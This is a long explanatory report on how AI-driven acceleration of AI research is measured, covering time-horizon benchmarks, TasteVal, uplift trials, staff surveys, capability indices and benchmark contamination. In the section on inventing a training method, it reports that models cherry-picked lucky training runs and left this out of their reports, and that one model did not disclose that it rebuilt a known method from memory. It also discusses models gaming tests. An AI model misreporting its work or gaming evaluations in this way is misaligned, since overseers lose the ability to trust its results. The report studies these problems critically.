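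An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it changes the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months. Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and has asked METR for it.

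The estimated doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a revised version of its measurements, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These figures imply growth of about 4.6 and 6.9 times a year, respectively. The margins of error overlap, but the change shows why a modest difference between two published doubling times should not be called an acceleration.

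Long tasks are the weak point of these tests because they are rare and expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work. Cotra notes that METR more often guesses the human times for its longest tasks, and that by March few tasks in its collection were still too hard for the leading models. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR intended its new tasks to address this, but they are longer, so they present the same difficulty.

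Doubling the time a task takes humans also may not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through both ranges mixes easy doublings with hard ones. A good fit to past data also doesn't show how the trend will continue. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the earlier data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

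The largest discrepancy is between benchmark tasks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may be an artefact, though probably not all of it, because Naam converted the benchmark figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale, and the 80% point is the less reliable part of the curve. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while a company's work often has neither.

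### TasteVal

A task with a score to improve can also test how well a researcher chooses experiments, which matters when computing power is scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure this skill separately from coding. On each of eight research problems, a "Researcher" (the model or human under test) works with a "Coder" (always Claude Opus 4.8). The Researcher describes an experiment in words. The Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the result without being told whether the Researcher is a human or a model. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the two continue until they have used 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The problems include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them.

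Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the problems for comparison with the models. They had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field before starting, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than a typical expert's result.

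The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert.

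Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when they scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computation it took, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. Doubling every 3.0 months amounts to a sixteenfold gain in a year, while doubling every 14.6 months amounts to a gain of about 1.8 times.

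The two measures probably differ because, in many optimization problems, the score rises quickly at first and then slowly. A model with slightly better early ideas may pass the expert's final score after 10 hours instead of 40, which gives it a multiplier of 4, and still end up only a few percent ahead. Both measures are reasonable. Computing time is scarce in AI laboratories, so efficiency is valuable, but a laboratory that needs a better final result gains less. Anyone using TasteVal to argue for or against an acceleration would need to say beforehand which measure counts.

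Two checks make the design more convincing. Separating Researcher from Coder didn't seem to hold models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the split and 0.80 when it did everything itself. An automated auditor also found no cheating in the official results of the four newest leading models, and people then confirmed its findings.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, models had to work out what counted as progress, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never attempted this harder version, but it is closer to real research because laboratories rarely have a clean score to aim at. In the transcripts, good experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to measure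 this variation.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, one with no counterpart in the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts. Experts mostly combined known methods, as the better models did. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or invention may not improve results on these problems.

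### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that tests invention more directly, by having a model develop a new way of training language models after their initial training. For comparison, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen that paper. Each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, and neither had internet access.

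On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but Sol's method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of training time and only changes allowed by the rules were counted. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

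In their reports, both models made their work look better than it was. After failing to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves, and at a company such checking would use up some of the time AI had saved.

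The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory, which it didn't disclose in its report. Fable 5.1 began implementing SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results. No model matched the original paper, not even the two that had probably seen it in training, so implementing an idea seems to be difficult, not just coming up with it.

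The test sets a hard standard for success because Epoch AI picked a published method already known to work, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably don't produce one. A fair human comparison would give several research teams the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours and count how many came close to SDPO. The test also covered only one problem and a few models, which is too little to estimate how often models invent methods in general. The result is evidence that these models couldn't reliably invent training methods, but weaker evidence that they were worse at it than an average researcher.

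### Answering an open research question

SDPO's goal could be measured with a number, but much research begins with a question whose answer can't be scored numerically, so somebody has to judge it. Conference reviewers could do this, but they are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit dozens of AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

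In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had just written a paper, but not yet published it, to grade an AI agent's answer to the same research question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answers online, and few people are better placed to judge its work than these researchers. One of the two questions was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data an AI model for tabular data was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments.

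The authors gave the persona paper 2 and the other paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

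The agents failed at deciding what to do with a result. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. The AI reviewers they had criticize their drafts largely raised the same problems as the human authors did later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

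Two questions is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own views on how to answer the questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Their low scores might reflect a preference for their own approach, although many of their complaints, such as that a paper drew a sweeping conclusion from a handful of tests, don't depend on taste. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. Opus 4.8 scored below the expert baseline on TasteVal, while the later Opus 5.5 scored well above it. Some of the contrast between TasteVal's encouraging result and these rejections is therefore due to differences between the models.

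### Which parts of research the tests cover

In all of these tests, people chose the problem before the AI started.

| Test | Who chooses the problem | Who designs experiments | Who writes the code | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon tasks | Testers | AI, where the task needs any | AI | Mostly automatic scoring |
| TasteVal | Testers | AI | A fixed coding agent | Automatic scoring |
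| Epoch AI's training-method test | Testers | AI | AI | Automatic scoring and human checks |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original paper | AI | AI | Grades from those authors |

Together, the tests cover much of the work between receiving a problem and handing in an answer. Models do best when they can try something, get a reliable score within minutes and try again. They do worse as the score gets slower or vaguer, and they did badly in the two studies without a ready-made path to the answer. So far, evidence from the newest models fits this pattern. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,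 Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Choosing what to work on needs separate tests, and the existing ones are indirect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, then checked whether models agreed. Fable 5 chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with better judgment than the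 field would lose points where it disagreed. Finding out who was right would require carrying out the rejected proposals.

The tests are also small in scale. TasteVal uses one chip, and Zou and colleagues limit each trial run to 40 minutes on one chip. No outside group can afford to repeatedly test how well AI plans and monitors training runs on thousands of chips. None of the tests include sharing a codebase with hundreds of colleagues or competing with them for chips.

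### Why ability is not yet acceleration

Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an engineer 27 hours by hand. If the engineer needs one hour to check the result and has to start from scratch after a failure, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 27, or 14.5 hours, and the work goes about 1.9 times as fast. With the same horizon, the speedup falls to about 1.5 times if checking takes five hours and disappears if it takes 13.5. METR similarly argued in its January note that turning a horizon into uplift requires data on how people actually work with AI, such as detailed logs or screen recordings.

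Conversely, a low score on these tests doesn't rule out acceleration. A model that loses to experts could still speed up a laboratory considerably if it is cheap. A company could buy about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 at a TasteVal problem for the price of one expert's attempt, and keep the best. An agent that can't write a publishable paper may still save a researcher weeks by running the experiments for one.

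Comparing AI with humans also doesn't directly measure how much more a laboratory achieves with AI than without it. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would mean 2.3 times as much progress per experiment only if the company's own researchers were as good as the expert baseline, its problems resembled TasteVal's, and the model took over all of the choices that people now make. Forecasts can depend heavily on such assumptions. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into a forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that progress on problems with quick, clean scores carries over to the work of a leading laboratory.

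Evaluators already treat high scores with caution. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, and it relied on much more internal information for its later estimate of acceleration at Anthropic. Experiments with human participants can provide some of the evidence that these tests lack. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

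## Speed-up measured among researchers and inside AI companies

A randomized experiment with people can measure uplift directly. The experimenters randomly assign each of a developer's tasks to be done with or without AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so any difference in how long they take is the effect of the AI. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind from February to June 2025, paying experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects.

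The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers estimated after the study that AI had cut their time by about 20%. METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The tools have also improved so much since then that the 19% is mostly of historical interest. But these developers had just done the work with and without AI and still mistook a slowdown for a speed-up, which is a reason to distrust anyone who estimates their own uplift from memory.

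### Why the second trial went wrong

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. As in the first trial, a developer described a task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developer recorded the time it took. With AI, the returning developers needed 18% less time per task (interval: 38% less to 9% more), which made them 1.22 times as fast. The new developers needed 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more), which made them 1.04 times as fast.

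METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were often missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

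For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured time saving is 10%. Over all ten tasks, the time falls from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. But 37% overstates the AI's value if the two long tasks were "Cadillac tasks" that the developer would never have done by hand. In a May note, METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. A trial in which developers choose their own tasks can't easily separate the three.

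Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the hard ones, the finished ones make work by hand look faster than it is, which hides some of AI's benefit. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data, using deliberately high values to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data overall. That is still far below the twofold and threefold gains people report in surveys. However, nobody timed the missing tasks, so any such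 correction depends on a guess about them.

The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial gets worse as the effect it measures grows. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would sign up if they might have to do all their work without AI.

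### Comparing two models on one task

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided much of this trouble. All participants used AI on the same task, so nobody had to give up AI or could hold back the tasks best suited to it. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result in 4.4 hours, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

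This is uplift relative to an older model, not relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.2 times as fast as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 already doubles their speed, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. Evaluators could compare each model with its successor and multiply the results to track uplift over the years without asking anyone to give up AI. The errors would also multiply, so overestimating by 10% at each of five steps would make the total 61% too high.

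The task also suits AI well because a script's running time is a clear score. As with TasteVal's compute multiplier, a ratio of times can make a small lead look large. So the 1.8 shows that the method can work, but it is a poor measure of how much faster research in general has become.

### Asking the staff

A company can easily ask its researchers about their own uplift, and the answers cover their real work. *wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a thread about one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany its models. Heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The thread's author suspected that the numbers were inflated.

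A mean so far above the median implies that some people gave very high answers. If five people answer 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.5 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is about 3.2. Both are correct summaries, so a company that hasn't said in advance which it will use can pick the one it prefers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including its own staff, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the survey measured it. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers about value than any other group. METR thinks this might be because they had its earlier findings about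 perceived and actual productivity in mind, which would mean that the answers depend partly on what respondents have read.

The survey figure for March 2025 can be roughly checked against METR's first trial, which was under way that month. Survey respondents recalled a gain of 1.3, whereas developers in the trial worked at 1/1.19, or 0.84, of their normal speed. The survey figure is about 1.5 times the measured one. If the March 2026 figure is too high by the same factor, the reported gain of 2 would be 1.3. This corrected figure is too crude to quote as an estimate, because the two groups did different work and the survey asked about value while the trial measured speed. Still, errors as large as those METR has already observed could account for most of a reported doubling.

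### The survey in Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous research, so those tests could no longer support the claim. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

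METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized how Anthropic had obtained and counted those answers. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers can't show that the chance is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

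The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could easily tell which answer suited the company, and METR thinks it plausible that this influenced some of them.

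Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, contacting only these five was a mistake, because some of the other eleven may have misread the question in the opposite direction. Correcting errors in only one direction skews the total even if every correction is right.

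One of the five never directly answered the key question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, and wrote an updated version on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one person didn't answer directly.

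METR treated the sample size as a minor issue, but 16 people is a small sample for ruling something out. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no without any follow-up, the result would still be compatible with about 17% of the staff disagreeing, by the usual 95% standard.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a risky field after months of public use. It also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out acceleration. Progress could still be much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only set the direction.

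### How a capability index works

Trials and surveys measure how fast people work, while a capability index measures how fast the resulting models improve, which is closer to what acceleration means in a safety policy. No single benchmark can track this improvement for long, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. An index therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale.

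The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula from educational testing. Each model *m* has a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a steepness a_b. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best match all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. The second step adds fewer percentage points because scores rise more slowly near a test's ceiling, but the index counts both steps as equal. Models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as long as enough other models were tested on both.

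The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. That doesn't matter for a statement such as "scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before", because a change of unit affects both rates equally. It does matter whether ten points represent the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The formula assumes they do, but no experiment establishes this. Benchmark designers also respond to the latest models, and developers to the latest benchmarks. Another LessWrong contributor, dprkay (2026), suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that this may make index scores tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like.

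An analyst looking for a change of pace also has to choose what shape of trend to fit. Epoch AI compared several, including a single straight line, straight lines with a break between them, and curves that steepen gradually. If progress follows two straight lines, the acceleration is the ratio of their slopes, but if it follows a curve, the acceleration depends on which two periods the analyst compares.

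### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR relied on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of this index, to assess the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing data. Lorica notes that the data included results for unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

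METR estimates that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analyzing the data. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is also outside the interval. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration and favour the lower estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case including the rivals would distort the comparison, favouring the higher estimate.

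METR's headline figure of about 2 applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which seems right given how much the analysis choices affect the estimate.

One of those choices is how to treat a sudden jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its previous flagship, Opus. A larger model can raise the index score once without speeding up later progress, but a straight line through the points before and after will still look steeper. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the data. dprkay had an AI redraw METR's published graph with both a jump and a change in slope, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new trend ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave 1.69. These lines are fitted to few, noisy points, so the difference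 from 1.9 may mean little. Still, they suggest that some of the measured acceleration could be a one-time gain.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but is very unsure, and it thinks other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025.

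The 80% applies only to the increase over the earlier pace. With an acceleration of 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI's contribution would therefore have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and other causes would account for the remaining 0.18. In general,

pace due to AI = 1 + (AI's share) × (acceleration − 1)

The table applies this to four of METR's estimates.

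| Acceleration relative to the earlier pace | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.90 |

The 1.7 is relative to the period before October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. A comparison with no AI at all needs a different calculation. Without the extra 0.72, the present pace of 1.9 would be 1.18, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. Also removing the help researchers had before October 2025 would lower the 1.18 and raise the ratio.

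Unless AI's share is much smaller than METR thinks, uncertainty about the acceleration matters more than uncertainty about the share. However, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong suggests that the share could be small. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited coding agents with this, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems a year or so later than OpenAI did.

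Several pieces of evidence support this explanation. It fits METR's view that something other than AI assistance influenced the change in late 2025. It also explains why nostalgebraist finds only one speed-up at each company, which would be puzzling if AI were the cause, since OpenAI has good coding agents too. People inside Anthropic also had different explanations. According to dprkay, METR's report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, and two of them named hiring as a leading factor. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

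Later data should help decide between the explanations. If Anthropic made a one-time change to its training, its index scores should continue along a steeper but straight line. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models get better at research. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2, which would suggest that AI assistance is the main cause. But dprkay allows that the pattern may be noise.

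### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in its research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

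The following month, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If improvements get harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Its index would then rise steadily, even though progress would have slowed without AI. A steady trend is therefore evidence against acceleration relative to the past, but only weak evidence against acceleration relative to a laboratory without AI. The pace may also have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant faster releases rather than faster growth in capability.

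Outsiders also can't check Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's above-trend score without data on compute and staffing, which METR did have for Anthropic.

### Which errors another method can expose

Because the methods tend to fail in different ways, evaluators can use some of them to check others.

| Method | Likely error | A way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with and without AI | The people and tasks that benefit most stay out, so the estimate is too low | Ask people what they declined to do, and assign fixed tasks |
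| Comparison of models on a fixed task | The task suits AI unusually well | Records of time and output from ordinary work |
| Staff survey | People misjudge their speed or favour a convenient answer | Time some of the same people in a trial |
| Capability index | Benchmark tuning, a one-time jump or extra resources look like AI's effect | Other developers' scores, and data on compute and staffing |

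METR could detect the error in developers' estimates of their speed-up because it also timed their work. A company could do the same with a random sample of its researchers and use the difference between estimated and measured speed-up to correct its staff survey. Surveys can also correct trials. METR learned by asking developers that they were holding tasks back, which the timings alone would not have revealed.

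Checking a survey against an index is harder, because it requires a formula for turning uplift into progress. Under Redwood Research's central assumptions, a pace 1.72 times the old one requires a serial uplift of about 3.8, close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But Kwa's central estimate from the amount of merged code was only about 2.5. Under the same assumptions, that would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's result with all developers included. METR's assessment thus seems to support both uplift figures. With other plausible values for the importance of labour, the uplift needed for a pace of 1.72 ranges from just under 3 to more than 10. An index might therefore reveal that a survey was wrong by a factor of five, but probably not by a factor of two.

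None of these comparisons would reveal an error that the methods share. METR's pilot used a task with a clear score, a capability index depends on benchmarks with checkable answers, and METR's twofold estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If AI sped up only that kind of work, the pilot and the index would both show a large effect and appear to confirm each other. Even coding benchmarks miss much of what matters in practice. METR reported in a March 2026 *Notes* entry that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

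Public records of results offer a more independent check because they don't depend on what employees believe about their own speed. METR has examined whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have become more frequent, and has separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. However, public records can't include the research that companies keep secret.

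## How scores come out too high or too low

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before depends on a capability index, which is only as reliable as the benchmark scores that go into it. Those scores can be too high or too low. One cause is gaming, which means changing a score without a matching change in the ability or effect it is meant to measure.

Gaming in this sense doesn't require bad intent. NIST, the US government's standards agency, applies a similar criterion to AI systems that cheat on tests. It considers a measurement spoiled if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. A company that accidentally trains on a test's answers deserves less blame than one that does it on purpose, but its score is just as useless.

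Honest errors come from a stroke of luck or a fault in the test that nobody exploits. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports many such faults in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The June revision corrected 135 of the roughly 340 problems and removed another 12. A test can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when a company cites a sound test of coding speed as evidence that its research as a whole has sped up.

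Some cases are hard to classify. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so this broke no rule. Finding the right paper is also a research skill, though not quite the one the author meant to test.

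The most important borderline case for acceleration is training a model on tasks of the same kind as the test. Suppose a laboratory expects evaluators to ask its next model to speed up training scripts, so it trains the model on ten thousand such exercises, none copied from the test. The model gets better at speeding up scripts, and the higher score accurately reflects that skill. But if people read the score as a sign of general research ability, it overstates how much the model has improved.

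Checking training data for copied test items can't show whether practice on one kind of task helps with anything else. This is true even of a thorough check like the one in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks and looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. To find out whether the practice helps more widely, evaluators need new tasks that require the same ability in a different form. If a model gains 20 points on the familiar test and 18 on the new tasks, most of the gain is real, but if it gains only 2 on the new tasks, the laboratory has mostly taught it the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for pursuing high scores while models lag at the underlying ability.

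### Test answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug or missing feature from an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. The benchmark was also relevant to OpenAI's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do software engineering autonomously was a key component of one of the policy's risk levels.

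SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public projects, so many AI developers' training data include the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all recalled the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recalled both for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

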